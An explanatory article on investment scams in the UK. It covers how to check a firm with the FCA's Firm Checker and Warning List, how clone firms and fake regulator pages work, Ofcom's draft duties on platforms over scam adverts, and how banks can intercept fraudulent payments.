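For someone deciding whether to invest, the offer is often a better clue to a scam than the video. In the invented example at the start, £250 appeared to become £410 in two weeks, a gain of 64%. At that rate it would be worth more than £90 million after a year, which is implausible however convincing the account manager looks on video.

Less absurd promises can fail the same test. A "guaranteed" 10% a month would turn £1,000 into about £3,140 in a year. Anyone who could reliably do that could borrow from a bank and become rich without advertising to strangers. High returns come with a risk of loss, so an offer of very high returns with no risk is a strong sign of fraud, whoever seems to be recommending it.

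Pressure to act quickly is another warning sign, though a weaker one, because honest companies also have deadlines. The pressure works partly by leaving no time for checks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI deepfakes are now convincing enough to trick people easily*, reports that more than half of UK scam victims paid within 30 minutes. That figure includes quick scams such as fake delivery alerts as well as investment scams, which often take weeks. Even so, an investor loses very little by waiting a day before paying if the investment is real.

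The clearest warning may be a request for money, especially if it involves a transfer to a private individual, a cryptocurrency wallet or a "safe account". A cloned voice can make such a request sound genuine. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, recommends placing a call yourself. The quality of the clone doesn't matter if the number comes from somewhere other than the message.

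Even so, people may not stop. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often complied with scam calls despite saying they were suspicious. Many of the FCA's younger respondents in October also saw nothing unusual in common sales tactics. Someone who has spent three weeks talking to a new friend may see an unlikely return as a lucky opportunity.

Fraudsters can also make the offer look reasonable. A fake bond advertised at 6% a year, in the name of a real investment company and with no deadline, would not seem too good to be true. AI may do the most damage with offers like this, because poor English or a clumsy website might once have been their only visible fault. Buyers could not detect the scam from the video or the offer, and would have to check the firm and its contact details independently.

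## Checking a firm before investing

A person offered the fake 6% bond could still check the seller against the FCA's records. AI can help a fraudster imitate a celebrity, write fluent English and build a professional-looking website, but it can't add his firm to those records. This check also works against investment frauds that don't involve AI.

People have tended to judge a firm by how it approaches them. In a 2023 FCA survey reported by Finance Magnates, investors who had avoided scams most often named mistakes and requests for personal information as warning signs (34% each), followed by unsolicited contact (33%) and high-pressure selling (26%). Fraudsters can now use a chatbot to remove most of the mistakes.

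Looking up a firm on the register should also produce fewer false alarms than studying the video. Almost every firm that provides financial services in the UK has to be authorised or registered, so an honest one will normally be listed.

### How Firm Checker works

The FCA publicly launched Firm Checker in December 2025, but in its 2025/26 annual report it dated the tool's introduction to January 2025. That may be a slip. However, *Clone firms and individuals* (2016), an FCA guidance page last updated in May 2025, already explains how to use the tool, so an early version was probably online well before the launch.

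The check has four steps:

1. Search for the firm by name.
2. Select the product or service on offer.
3. See whether the firm is authorised and has permission for that service.
4. Take the firm's contact details from the tool and use them to get in touch.

FIN's *FCA launches "Firm Checker"* (2025) lists the details the tool shows: the firm's name, trading name, address, phone number, website and firm reference number, which the FCA uses to identify it. A green or red bar shows whether the firm has permission, according to the law firm Spencer West's *FCA launches Firm Checker*.

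Even the first step, searching for the firm, can need some care. Which?'s *FCA launches new Firm Checker tool to fight scams* describes a search for HSBC that returned 16 firms, five of them unauthorised. Users can narrow the results with a company number, postcode, website or firm reference number.

The FCA words the fourth step in two ways. In its guidance on clone firms, it tells people to make sure the details they were given match those on the tool. In the November release, as Actuarial Post carried it, the FCA tells them to use the details on the tool. The second version is safer because some fraudsters send people to the genuine firm's website but give them a different phone number, and others fake the number that a phone displays. A matching web address or incoming number is therefore weak evidence that the contact is genuine. The FCA (2021) says fraudsters can even fake its own switchboard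 numbers. Hanging up and ringing the listed number avoids both tricks.

### The Register and the Warning List

Firm Checker is a simplified version of the Financial Services Register, the full public record of authorised firms. Spencer West says the new tool responds to longstanding criticism that the public found the Register hard to use.

The FCA kept Firm Checker simple by leaving out individuals, past fines, restrictions on crypto activities, and whether a firm can hold clients' money or approve other companies' promotions. Permission to approve promotions matters when an unauthorised company says that an authorised firm approved its advert. That can be legal, but verifying the claim requires the Register. The Register also keeps entries for firms that have lost their authorisation, which Firm Checker removes.

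Adverts can also use the word "registered" to mislead people. The FCA's *How to check a firm or individual is authorised* (2023) explains that a registered firm has met certain requirements but can't provide services that need authorisation. A registered firm's customers are unlikely to have access to the compensation scheme or the ombudsman.

The Warning List contains firms and individuals that the FCA is concerned are operating without its permission. The FCA (2016) says it looks into every report it receives and adds firms "as soon as possible". It doesn't say how much evidence it needs or how long this usually takes. The list had 18,582 entries at one point in 2026. Of the first 25 entries, seven were clones, and five of those copied firms that the FCA had authorised.

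The FCA issued 2,329 warnings in 2025, only 4% more than in 2024, although reports of investment fraud to the police rose by 31%. About two-thirds of the warnings (1,528) concerned crypto, according to the FCA's *Information on crypto-related alerts* (2026). Some warnings include details that help people recognise an approach. For example, one entry in TradeInformer's *FCA Flags Eleven Unauthorized Firms in Latest Daily Warning* (2026) gives the phone number that a clone of a loan company was using.

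These warnings also appear in Firm Checker, so most people don't need to search the list separately.

### An unknown firm

One of the recent entries on the Warning List is a website called Trader AI. Someone who saw an advert for it before the FCA issued its warning would have found no match for the name on either Firm Checker or the Warning List.

If a firm offers a trading service to the public but isn't among the firms with permission to do so, an investor can reject it without checking further. The absence of an FCA warning doesn't clear the firm, even if the seller says it does, because the FCA can't warn about a firm it hasn't heard of, and it says that unauthorised firms often change their names.

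There may be an innocent explanation, such as a product the FCA doesn't regulate or a trading name she has misspelled. She can ring the FCA's helpline to ask. If she had searched after the FCA added Trader AI to the list, she would have seen the warning.

### A clone of a real firm

The same list includes a clone of an authorised firm. The clone used two web addresses built from shortened forms of "Société Générale", the name of a French bank. In an invented example, a man fills in an online form about savings bonds, and the next day someone claiming to be an adviser from the bank rings to offer him a bond at 6%.

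The investor searches Firm Checker for the bank and finds it. He selects the service, and the bar is green. The firm reference number in the adviser's brochure is correct because the fraudsters copied it from the Register. He has completed three of the four steps, and the results are accurate, but they describe the real bank, not the fraudsters.

An investor may notice that the web address in a firm's brochure differs from the one on Firm Checker. The adviser may say that private clients have a separate site and the FCA's details are out of date, which is a known excuse. The FCA says its details are unlikely to be out of date because it updates Firm Checker and the Register every 24 hours on average.

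The contact details the FCA publishes may be out of date, because firms supply them and most have to update or confirm them only once a year. Even if the FCA published every change within a day, it could still show an old phone number if a firm hadn't reported the new one. The tool shows whether a firm has confirmed its details, and anyone still unsure can contact the helpline.

City of London Police call Firm Checker one of the most effective ways to avoid cloned firms. For example, someone offered a bond in a bank's name can ring the number listed on the tool and learn that the bank has never heard of the adviser or the bond. But a person who sees the green bar and doesn't ring the number may be more willing to pay a clone than they were before checking.

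### When people skip the check

Only 38% of under-35s told the FCA they would check a firm before investing. RegTech Analyst's *FCA launches Firm Checker after 700,000 scam victims* reports that 72% of adults say they always or usually reject unsolicited approaches about investments or pensions, but the FCA believes too many miss the final step of checking the firm. The FCA's 2026 campaign put a fake cash machine in London's Waterloo station that offered commuters the chance to "give away a fortune". When they came closer, the screen opened to show the FCA's mascot, Emil the Seal, with a warning about investment scams.

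Overconfidence is one likely reason investors don't check a firm. *Overconfident investors are more likely to fall for scams, FINRA study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports research from the foundation of FINRA, which oversees American brokers. People who overestimated their investment knowledge were more susceptible to fraud and more likely to have been victims of it. This link doesn't prove that overconfidence causes losses, but someone who feels sure about an investment has less reason to look up the seller.

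Excited investors may also see checking a firm as a delay. The Independent reported an FCA survey in which 51% of investors had put more money into something than they intended because they feared missing out. In the same survey, 63% of people believed hype was a sign of a good opportunity.

### Fake check pages

Fraudsters also copy the FCA's websites and alter the warning pages so that a scam firm appears to be authorised. The FCA has warned about a copy of the Register at an address that combined the words "register" and "fca". The FCA's *Alert for firms* describes another fake site, whose address ended in .lc, the country code for Saint Lucia, instead of .uk.

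A victim who follows a link from an "account manager" to a page like this may think they have followed the regulator's advice. The links and contact details on the page may be genuine, because the fraudsters copied those too. The FCA tells people to check the address in the browser. Typing the address is safer than following a link, because small changes to it are easy to miss on a phone.

The FCA's guidance on fake FCA messages, last updated in January 2026, still lists spelling mistakes and poor grammar among the warning signs, although these errors are now a much less reliable sign of a scam.

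### What a green result doesn't cover

Authorised firms can also sell unregulated products. The FCA has more limited powers over these, and Firm Checker doesn't show some of them. *Investors risk losing savings with unregulated services, FCA warns* (Norman, 2026) reported a separate warning about such services in August.

The best-known British example is London Capital & Finance, which collapsed in 2019. The FCA had authorised the company, but the company sold unregulated mini-bonds, which were high-risk loans from the public. More than 11,000 people had invested about £237 million in them. If Firm Checker had existed then, people who searched for the company would have seen that it was authorised.

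The Gloster Report, the official inquiry into the FCA's handling of the company, heavily criticised the regulator in 2020. Complaints about other mini-bond sellers are still being considered. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2026), who reviews complaints against the FCA, acknowledged that the regulator had since taken significant measures to protect people in this market, but upheld a complaint about the FCA concerning Amyma, a firm involved in distributing mini-bonds.

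A regulated product from an authorised firm can still lose money. The FCA says that using an authorised firm greatly reduces the risk of harm but doesn't remove it. Firm Checker shows whether a firm has permission, but it can't confirm that an investment is sensible or that compensation will be available if something goes wrong.

### How many people use it

The FCA estimates that people had used Firm Checker more than 1.9 million times by the time it published its annual report in 2026. That is roughly 100,000 uses a month if the count began in January 2025, and more than twice that if it began at the public launch. Neither rate measures the number of people, since one person can make several searches and some users may work for banks or law firms.

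The FCA also says that warning messages about firms "helped protect" an average of 694 consumers a week, up 49%, after an advertising campaign at the start of 2026. It doesn't explain how it counted them. The simplest method would be to count everyone who saw a warning on the tool, but that would include some people who would never have paid and perhaps others who paid despite the warning.

If the 694 people counted each week had each avoided the average investment fraud loss in police figures, £25,612, the savings would come to about £924 million a year. That is more than all the investment fraud losses that victims reported in 2025, so many of the people counted must have been at risk of losing much less, or nothing.

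The FCA says it designed the tool for consumers and tested it with them to make sure it was effective and easy to use, but the launch release includes no results. A useful test would show people both genuine firms and clones, give half the participants Firm Checker, and count how many in each group agreed to pay. The results for clones would matter most, because they would show how many people stop checking once they see the green bar. The police could also ask fraud victims whether they had used the tool and what they had seen.

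### Whether training changes behaviour

The FCA has published a result for a different tool, the Hype Type Revealer, which it announced in November 2025. The FCA's *Welcome to the Hype Type Revealer* describes a simulated group chat that takes less than five minutes. Users choose a name and picture, then respond to a series of invented investment opportunities. At the end they get a "hype type" and personal tips.

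The FCA developed the tool with Influence At Work, a company that specialises in persuasion. According to LBC's *FCA launches tool to help investors recognise signs of investment hype*, the three types of investor are calm, informed and rational. Calm investors resist urgency, informed ones scrutinise what they are told, and rational ones do their research instead of following their gut. The tool then directs users to training tasks on the website of InvestSmart, the FCA's campaign for better investment decisions.

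In initial testing, the training reduced high-risk investment decisions by 34.9%, and the effect was still evident after seven days, according to AiSeek's summary of the FCA's October release. The release's figure of 666 people is the sample size for a separate survey about horror films, not for this test.

The FCA's page for the tool explains the exercise but not the trial behind the 34.9% figure. It omits the number of participants, whether a comparison group went without the training, and what counted as a high-risk decision. If the figure is a relative reduction, as such figures usually are, high-risk decisions might have fallen, for example, from 40% of all decisions to 26%, or from 10% to 6.5%. The reduction "still evident" after a week could also have been smaller than the initial one.

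The result is encouraging for such a short exercise, and a group chat is a realistic setting because fraudsters use them. But a high-risk investment isn't the same as a fraud. Someone could learn to avoid a fashionable cryptocurrency and still buy the cloned bank's 6% bond, which looks like the cautious choice. The published result also doesn't show whether anyone became more likely to check a firm. And a week is a short time when a scam may come along a year later.

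### Whether warnings change behaviour

In a 2020 study of mini-bonds, which are legal products, the FCA found that a new risk warning helped investors understand how risky the product was. People may still take a risk they understand, and later experiments came closer to measuring decisions.

Delias, Farghly and colleagues reported three online FCA experiments in *Research Notes*. One tested warnings that went beyond the standard phrase "capital at risk". Another added "decision points", which made people pause and read before they could continue. Both changes made participants less likely to recommend the investment to a friend. In the third, decision points reduced the number of people who certified themselves as eligible to buy high-risk investments.

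*Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022) explains that anyone can now invest online in a few clicks, which leaves little time to think about losing the money. The pauses were meant to address this problem, and they seem to help, at least in an experiment where nobody's own savings are at stake.

A warning works for a legal investment because the FCA can require the firm to show it. A fraudster's website won't include one, so someone else has to put the warning where the victim will see it, perhaps beside the advert or in the banking app. Firm Checker can show a warning, but only to people who have already decided to check.

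### The burden on consumers

One objection to the FCA's advice is that it leaves much of the checking to the people with the least information. Investors have to remember to check every time, find the real website and understand that a green bar doesn't rule out a clone firm, and a fraudster can succeed if just one of them forgets. Companies that carry adverts or send payments could check firms in bulk, and a platform is better placed than each of its users to notice that an advertiser is already on the Warning List.

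The closest the FCA has come to an answer is a speech by its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, about people's ability to manage money. In *Resilient futures*, Rathi (2025) said the regulator couldn't solve these problems alone and called for coordinated action. Financial Planning Today reported that he wanted financial firms to back education and support services. Firms would then share the cost of helping consumers, but consumers would still have to make the final check themselves.

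The FCA describes Firm Checker as only one of several ways for people to protect themselves. It also acts against promoters directly. During a week of action in June 2025, the FCA and other regulators made 650 requests for social media companies to remove content from "finfluencers", people who promote investments online.

The advice is still worth following, since checking is free and could save someone's pension, but it is less convincing as the main defence for the whole population. Rathi said one in ten adults weren't confident that they could identify a scam, rising to 17% of people over 75. People who don't use the internet can ring the FCA's helpline, but they have to know it exists and think to ring before they pay.

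## How scam adverts reach people and what platforms must do

Platforms can check firms in bulk, and they have information that their users lack, such as who paid for an advert and which other accounts used the same card. But as of December 2026, the UK's legal duties on platforms to tackle fraudulent paid adverts are still not in force.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has drafted the rules that will bring them into effect. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) includes an estimate that between 181,000 and 202,000 people in the UK lose money to fraudulent adverts each year. Their losses total over £200 million, or about £1,000 each. That is far below the average loss to investment fraud, presumably because the estimate also covers fake shops and other scams that take smaller sums.

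Even if all £200 million had gone into fake investments, it would be less than a quarter of the investment fraud losses victims reported to the police in 2025. Ofcom chose cautious assumptions, so the true share may be higher. But better advert checks wouldn't stop fraudsters from finding victims through messages, phone calls and ordinary posts.

### Following an advert through a platform

#### Opening an account

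Fraudsters need an advertising account to promote a fake trading service. They can open one under an invented or stolen name, or take over one that belongs to a real business. A hijacked account may already have a payment card attached and a years-long history of harmless adverts. Checks on new customers won't catch the fraudster, because a genuine business opened the account.

Ofcom wants platforms to make advertising accounts harder to break into and to give owners an easy way to report a takeover. It also proposes that platforms repeat their checks when something relevant about an account changes. For example, a platform would have good reason to check a florist's account again if it suddenly started advertising cryptocurrency.

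#### Checking the advertiser

A platform needs to establish whether the person opening the account works for the business in the advert and whether that business is legally allowed to offer investments.

Ofcom suggests several ways to confirm the advertiser's connection to the business. The platform could send a one-time passcode to contact details on the Financial Services Register, check for a company credit card, or ask the advertiser to add a code to the settings of the business's web domain. Someone impersonating the bank in the earlier 6% bond example couldn't read a passcode sent to the bank's email address, but could add a code to a lookalike domain they had registered. The domain check therefore works only if the platform first confirms that the domain is the bank's.

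A fraudster who invents a company instead of copying one could pass all of these tests, because he does act for it. Only checking whether the company has FCA permission would catch him. Google has tied its verification of financial advertisers to the FCA since 2021, according to PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code*, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, later adopted a similar policy. Ofcom's draft would require all the platforms it covers to make similar checks.

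They work only if the platform recognises an advert as financial. An advertiser can describe his business as something else, and software that looks for words like "shares" may miss an offer presented as a news story.

#### Review before the advert runs

Most platforms review a new campaign before users see it. The reviews range from basic software checks to a person examining the whole advert. Reviewers can also look at the page the advert links to, which often reveals more than the advert itself.

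Fraudsters get past platforms' advert reviews with cloaking. Their website detects where a visitor comes from, then shows a harmless page to the platform's reviewers and the fake trading service to everyone else. Some fraudsters change the page after the advert has passed review.

Generative AI makes adverts harder to review because a fraudster can cheaply produce many versions of the same one, and a system that blocks one video may not recognise another version. Some platforms also offer advertisers their own AI tools for making adverts. Ofcom wants these companies to test whether criminals could misuse the tools and to fix any weaknesses, but this testing won't affect videos that fraudsters make with other software.

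#### The auction

An approved advert usually enters an automated auction. On a search engine, advertisers bid for the words people type, such as "best savings bonds", and typically pay only when someone clicks. On social media, they can also bid for results such as clicks or sign-ups, and the system tends to show the advert to users who seem likely to respond. This helps honest firms find customers, but it can also help fraudsters find victims without anyone at the platform intending it.

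A platform that runs the whole advertising process itself can identify the advertiser and examine the advert before it goes live. Other adverts pass through a chain of separate companies, and the platform that shows them may not know who bought the space. Some of the largest platforms use both methods. If a platform can't apply one of Ofcom's measures to adverts from outside companies, Ofcom proposes that it use "all reasonable endeavours" to put a version of the measure in place.

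#### Reports and removal

Once an advert is running, platforms depend partly on users to report it. In Ofcom's research, just over two in five adults who had interacted with a potentially fraudulent paid advert reported it.

Many people don't recognise scam adverts. When Ofcom showed people a fake advert featuring a public figure who had repeatedly said they don't do adverts, 23% thought it was genuine and 18% weren't sure. For a fraudulent advert on a search engine, the figures were 38% and 24%. Ofcom therefore wants platforms to give police and other expert bodies a dedicated channel for reporting scam adverts, and to provide searchable public libraries of adverts.

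Removing one advert doesn't stop the advertiser from posting another. According to AJ Bell's *Tech firms must "stamp out" scam adverts under UK's Ofcom proposals*, some big platforms apparently give scammers several warnings before banning them. Ofcom wants platforms to ban them after the first offence and run checks to stop them from returning under new accounts. Because a florist whose account is hijacked could then be banned by mistake over the hijacker's advert, Ofcom also proposes a right of appeal.

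### What Which? found in the advert libraries

In *Scams in plain sight*, an investigation for Which?, Lipson (2026) tested how well platforms were keeping out firms that the FCA considered suspicious. She took 300 recently published or updated FCA warnings and searched for the firms in the advert libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok, where the public can look up adverts that have run. Dozens had advertised on at least one platform at some point.

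One advertiser, Private Market Unlock, offered supposed investments in the rocket company SpaceX without FCA authorisation. Its website dated from 6 April 2026, and its adverts began running on Meta's platforms on 21 May. The FCA published a warning about it on 5 June, but the adverts continued until 8 June. They reached 5,457 people in the UK before Meta disabled the advertiser for breaking its advertising standards.

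The adverts ran on Meta for 15 days before the warning and three days after it. The last three days reflect badly on Meta, but checking the Warning List couldn't have stopped the adverts in the first 15 because the firm wasn't on it yet. Checking whether the firm had permission to promote investments could have stopped them on the first day. The advertiser had labelled its page "gaming video creator", which may explain why it avoided such a check.

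An investment scam needs very few victims to make money. These adverts reached 5,457 people, a tiny audience for Facebook, and there is no evidence that any of them paid. But one victim who lost £25,612, the average in police figures, would bring in about £4.70 for every person reached, probably many times what it cost to reach them.

Coverfast, which also calls itself TempDrive, should have been easier to catch. The FCA first warned about it in 2022 and describes it as a clone of two genuine firms. It advertised temporary motor insurance, not investments, and was the only firm that Lipson found in all three libraries. Its adverts on Meta and TikTok stopped in May 2026, but they were still appearing in Google's search results on 18 July. Two of the Meta adverts reached more than 21,000 people each. Platforms might have caught the firm years earlier by searching the Warning List, unless it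 was using a name that the FCA hadn't yet listed.

The investigation can't show how common fraudulent adverts are, because Lipson began with firms that the FCA had already identified. Most of the advertisers she found had run adverts before the FCA warned about them, so "dozens" isn't the number of firms that kept advertising after a warning. Platforms had since banned some of the advertisers or removed their adverts. More of the 300 firms could have advertised than she found, because a search by name misses any firm that used a different name in its adverts.

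The investigation wasn't specifically about AI, either. One SpaceX advert showed Nasa astronauts and rocket launches, and fraudsters could have made it from ordinary footage.

### The law on paid adverts

The general restriction on investment promotions applies to advertisers like Private Market Unlock, which the authorities may be unable to identify or reach. The Online Safety Act 2023 also places duties on the platforms that carry the adverts.

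Ofcom's *Annex 2* (2026) explains that these duties require a platform to have proportionate systems designed to prevent people from encountering fraudulent adverts, minimise how long the adverts stay up, and take them down swiftly once it becomes aware of them. What counts as proportionate depends particularly on the severity of the possible harm and how much control the platform has over where adverts appear.

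A paid advert counts as fraudulent if it amounts to an offence listed in the Act, such as fraud by false representation, falsely claiming to be authorised, or breaching the restriction on investment promotions. An unlawful promotion can therefore count as fraudulent even if the investment exists, and a platform doesn't have to prove that a video is a deepfake or find out where victims' money went.

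The platform needs reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present and that the advertiser has no defence. If an unknown firm is offering shares to the public, it would be strong evidence that the firm has no FCA authorisation and that nothing shows an authorised firm approved the advert.

The duty covers a platform's systems, so one scam advert doesn't automatically put the platform in breach. A company that adopts the measures in Ofcom's code will count as having complied, even if some fraudsters still get through. It can use other methods instead, but then it won't automatically count as having complied.

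#### Which services the duties cover

The advert duties apply to two groups of large services, which Ofcom (2026) listed in a register on 10 July. Category 1, which includes Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat, covers social media and similar services that recommend content to users. These services qualify with 34 million UK users, or with 7 million if users can also forward or share content. Category 2A covers search services with more than 7 million UK users.

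These duties don't cover smaller social networks or most ordinary websites. A fake celebrity endorsement in an advert on a local newspaper's website would still be illegal, but the newspaper wouldn't have to follow Ofcom's advert code.

Separate duties cover fraud in users' own posts, and these are already in force:

| | Paid adverts | Users' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | The largest social media and search services | All social media and similar services that the Act regulates |
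| Ofcom's code | Draft, published July 2026 | Final, published December 2024 |
| Duties in force in December 2026? | No | Yes |

Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, also said in a parliamentary answer in April that platforms already had to prevent users from encountering fraudulent content and remove it swiftly, but that the measures aimed specifically at fraudulent advertising were still to come. His answer is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026).

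Users can't easily tell which of the two sets of rules applies. When Ofcom tested people on six examples of adverts, only 3% identified all of them correctly. If an influencer promotes a scheme in an ordinary post without paying the platform, the rules for users' posts would apply.

"Boosted" posts are harder to classify. These are often ordinary posts that the user later pays the platform to show to more people. The platform makes the initial decision about whether a boosted post is still user content, which depends partly on the systems it used to place the post. For now, that decision can determine whether the platform has any duty under the Act to deal with a scam.

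The rules also count the page an advert links to as part of the advert on a search engine. On social media the page doesn't automatically count, though a platform can use what it knows about the page when judging the advert. An advert with a harmless-looking video that links to a fake trading page could therefore be harder to classify as fraudulent on Facebook than on Google.

#### Penalties

Once the duties are in force, Ofcom will be able to fine a company that breaches them up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The 10% figure is higher for any company with qualifying revenue above £180 million, so a platform with £50 billion in qualifying revenue could be fined up to £5 billion. Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams* gives the maximum as $24 million (roughly £18 million) in its opening summary,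 but explains the 10% rule later.

### When the duties will start

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and a year later Ofcom announced a significant delay to the advert code. In March 2025 the government said Ofcom expected to consult on the code by early 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025). Ofcom published the draft, with nearly 40 proposed measures, on 10 July 2026 and took comments until 2 October. It plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027.

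The code must then go to ministers and Parliament. Either House has 40 days to reject it. If neither does, it takes effect 21 days after Ofcom issues it. If Ofcom finished at the end of June 2027 and everyone acted immediately, the duties would start at the end of August. The 40 days don't normally include long parliamentary breaks, so the duties are more likely to start in autumn.

Ofcom planned a separate consultation in autumn 2026 on software that automatically detects fraudulent adverts. This measure could come later than the others, but it may be one of the most important for platforms that handle huge numbers of adverts.

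On 1 December 2026, five days after the FCA's warning, the Home Office and the Treasury backed Ofcom's proposals. Lucy Rigby, the Treasury minister responsible for financial services, said the proposals would help stop social media becoming a "scammer's paradise". She argued that people would expect a scam advert on television or in a newspaper to disappear immediately, but that social media seemed to be held to a different standard.

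The announcement didn't bring the duties into force or give an earlier date for them. Ministers are also working with the online advertising industry through a taskforce on malicious adverts, which should report in early 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026).

### The dispute over responsibility

#### Martin Lewis and consumer groups

Martin Lewis has campaigned against scam adverts for about ten years. After suing Facebook in 2018, he and other campaigners successfully pushed for the Online Safety Act to cover paid adverts. Puri reported that in summer 2026 Lewis described an email from an elderly disabled woman who had lost her life savings in a fake investment scheme.

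In May 2026 Lewis and Anabel Hoult, chief executive of Which?, wrote to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, about the delays. They contrasted the government's strong response to sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok with what they saw as weak action on fraud. They wanted ministers to instruct Ofcom to finish the advert code as soon as possible, and to explain how the government would hold platforms to account in the meantime. White (2026), in *Martin Lewis*, published the letter.

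Lewis said on television that the big technology companies weren't checking their customers, vetting adverts in advance or removing scams quickly enough. His first two criticisms are too sweeping, because Google verifies financial advertisers and most platforms review adverts before they run. But the Which? cases show that these checks can fail, and Ofcom says no major platform has all the measures that Ofcom is proposing.

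Lewis and Hoult's letter said that AI was driving a 55% increase in investment scams over the past year. UK Finance's figures for 2025 show smaller rises, 26% in cases and 40% in losses, and don't separate out AI. The letter also said that 66% of authorised push payment fraud began on major online platforms in the first half of 2025. If that is a share of cases, the platforms' share of the money lost could be much lower, because many online scams involve small purchases.

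#### The platforms' incentives and their defence

Lewis and Hoult argue that platforms have the technology to stop scams but lack a reason to use it. They cite an estimate that platforms earn about £3.8 billion a year from scam adverts aimed at Europeans. Ofcom similarly argues that users bear most of the cost of scam adverts, while platforms lose revenue by removing them, and extra checks make advertising slower and more expensive. Scams can also drive away users and honest advertisers, which gives platforms a reason to act, but Ofcom thinks this may not be enough.

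Ofcom also cites a November 2025 Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents. Reuters reported a projection by Meta that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. It said it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025 and that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

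These are substantial efforts, if the figures are right, but they don't show how well Meta's checks work. A platform may remove many adverts because it catches most scams or because it let many through in the first place. User reports could fall because there are fewer scams or because people no longer recognise them. Independent researchers could learn more by submitting harmless test adverts that claim to come from unauthorised firms and counting how many the platforms accept.

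Platforms can also reasonably object that television is an imperfect comparison, because broadcasters deal with far fewer advertisers and a small business can buy an online advert in minutes for little money. Ofcom accepts that its measures could be expensive but thinks the reduction in harm would justify the cost. Limiting the strictest checks to financial adverts would spare most small businesses the extra work, provided platforms could reliably identify those adverts.

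#### Banks and the cost of refunds

Banks must reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending a payment, while the platform that sold the advert generally contributes nothing. Banks have long argued that technology companies should share the cost. UK Finance and the payments company Revolut were among the organisations that pressed Ofcom to do more about scam adverts.

The Online Safety Act doesn't require platforms to compensate victims or banks, and any fines would go to the government. Making platforms share the cost would give them a more direct reason to prevent fraud. But dividing the loss could be difficult when a victim sees an advert on one service, talks to the fraudster on another and pays through a cryptocurrency exchange.

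EU negotiators agreed on a narrower approach in November 2025. Under their deal, a platform would owe money to a bank that had reimbursed a victim only if someone had reported the fraudulent content to the platform and the platform had failed to remove it. Such a rule might have applied to a Coverfast advert that someone had reported, but probably not to Private Market Unlock's first 15 days.

#### The FCA's limited powers

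The FCA has much less power over platforms than over financial firms. It can publish a warning, prosecute an unauthorised promoter it can find, and ask a platform to remove an advert. It can't impose fines under the Online Safety Act, because Ofcom enforces that law.

The restriction on investment promotions sometimes applies to companies that pass on a promotion as well as those that create it. But there are exemptions for businesses that merely carry other people's material, so the restriction is not a simple way to punish a platform for every scam advert.

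Steve Smart of the FCA supported Ofcom's proposals in July and said technology firms "don't have to wait for these new rules and should step up now." The FCA's records are already public, so platforms could check every new financial advertiser against the Register and compare existing advertisers with the Warning List daily. Until the new duties start, the FCA depends largely on platforms making these checks voluntarily.

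## What happens after the money is sent

If a scam advert gets past a platform's checks and the victim decides to pay, the banks have the next chance to stop the fraud. They have little time because most victims of authorised push payment fraud use Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant system for bank transfers. It carried 80% of the £576.4 million they lost in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

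Banks have several chances to stop an investment fraud. The average case in 2025 involved nearly four payments of about £3,900 each. But the early payments are often small and look normal, which makes it harder for a bank to notice when the amounts start to grow.

### Chances to stop the payment

#### The victim's bank

Before a customer pays someone new, the bank usually runs Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. The check works well when a fraudster poses as the customer's solicitor and sends new bank details, because the account isn't in the solicitor's name. It works less well in investment fraud, where the fraudster can give the victim the real name on the account. With the cloned bank's 6% bond described earlier, the check might show a mismatch, but the fake adviser could say that the bank uses a separate client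 account.

Banks also show warnings in their apps, but UK Finance admits that people who trust the payee are likely to go ahead anyway. Fraudsters may tell victims how to answer when the bank asks what a payment is for.

Software can look for signs that the customer isn't acting freely. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, say it can find small changes in how people use their accounts, even when the account holder is the one who logged in. For example, someone taking instructions over the phone might pause in unusual places. The companies have an interest in recommending such software, and they don't give a detection rate for investment scams.

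Since October 2024, UK law has let banks hold a payment for up to four business days while they make enquiries, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. That leaves plenty of time to call the firm on the number in Firm Checker, though the victim could also use the delay to ask the fraudster what to tell the bank.

Bank staff can call the police to a branch under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. In 2025 it led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests, and stopped criminals from taking £58.8 million. But victims made only about 1% of their authorised fraud payments in branches, compared with 79% through mobile banking.

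#### The receiving account

The money usually goes to a "mule" account, which belongs to someone who moves money for criminals, sometimes under threat. Criminals also open accounts under invented identities. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say some criminals use deepfakes to get past the selfie checks that banks run on new customers.

When a victim reports the fraud, their bank can use a shared system to alert the receiving bank, which can freeze whatever is left. If £20,000 arrives at 2:00 and the fraudsters move £18,500 of it by 2:30, a freeze at 3:00 saves £1,500, unless the next bank in the chain also acts in time. Police can ask a court for a longer freeze while they investigate.

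#### Cryptocurrency and overseas accounts

Fraudsters often turn the money into cryptocurrency or send it abroad. In other cases, they persuade the victim to buy cryptocurrency and send it to them. Nobody can reverse a completed cryptocurrency transfer the way a bank can return a payment, but investigators can often trace the coins on a public ledger and ask an exchange to freeze any it receives.

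The National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), on the work of its National Economic Crime Centre (NECC), describes Operation Atlantic. In this operation, British, American and Canadian authorities worked with cryptocurrency companies against "approval phishing", a trick that gets victims to give fraudsters access to their crypto wallets. They identified 20,000 victims and froze more than $12 million. That is about $600 per victim, though some of those people were at risk and may not have lost anything yet. The report dates the operation to March 2025, just before the year it covers.

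Losses to authorised fraud through international payments also rose, from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024 and £69.6 million in 2025. Fraudsters may be using these payments to avoid the UK's refund rules, which don't cover them. The rules can't explain all of the growth, because losses nearly doubled in 2024, when the rules were in force for less than three months.

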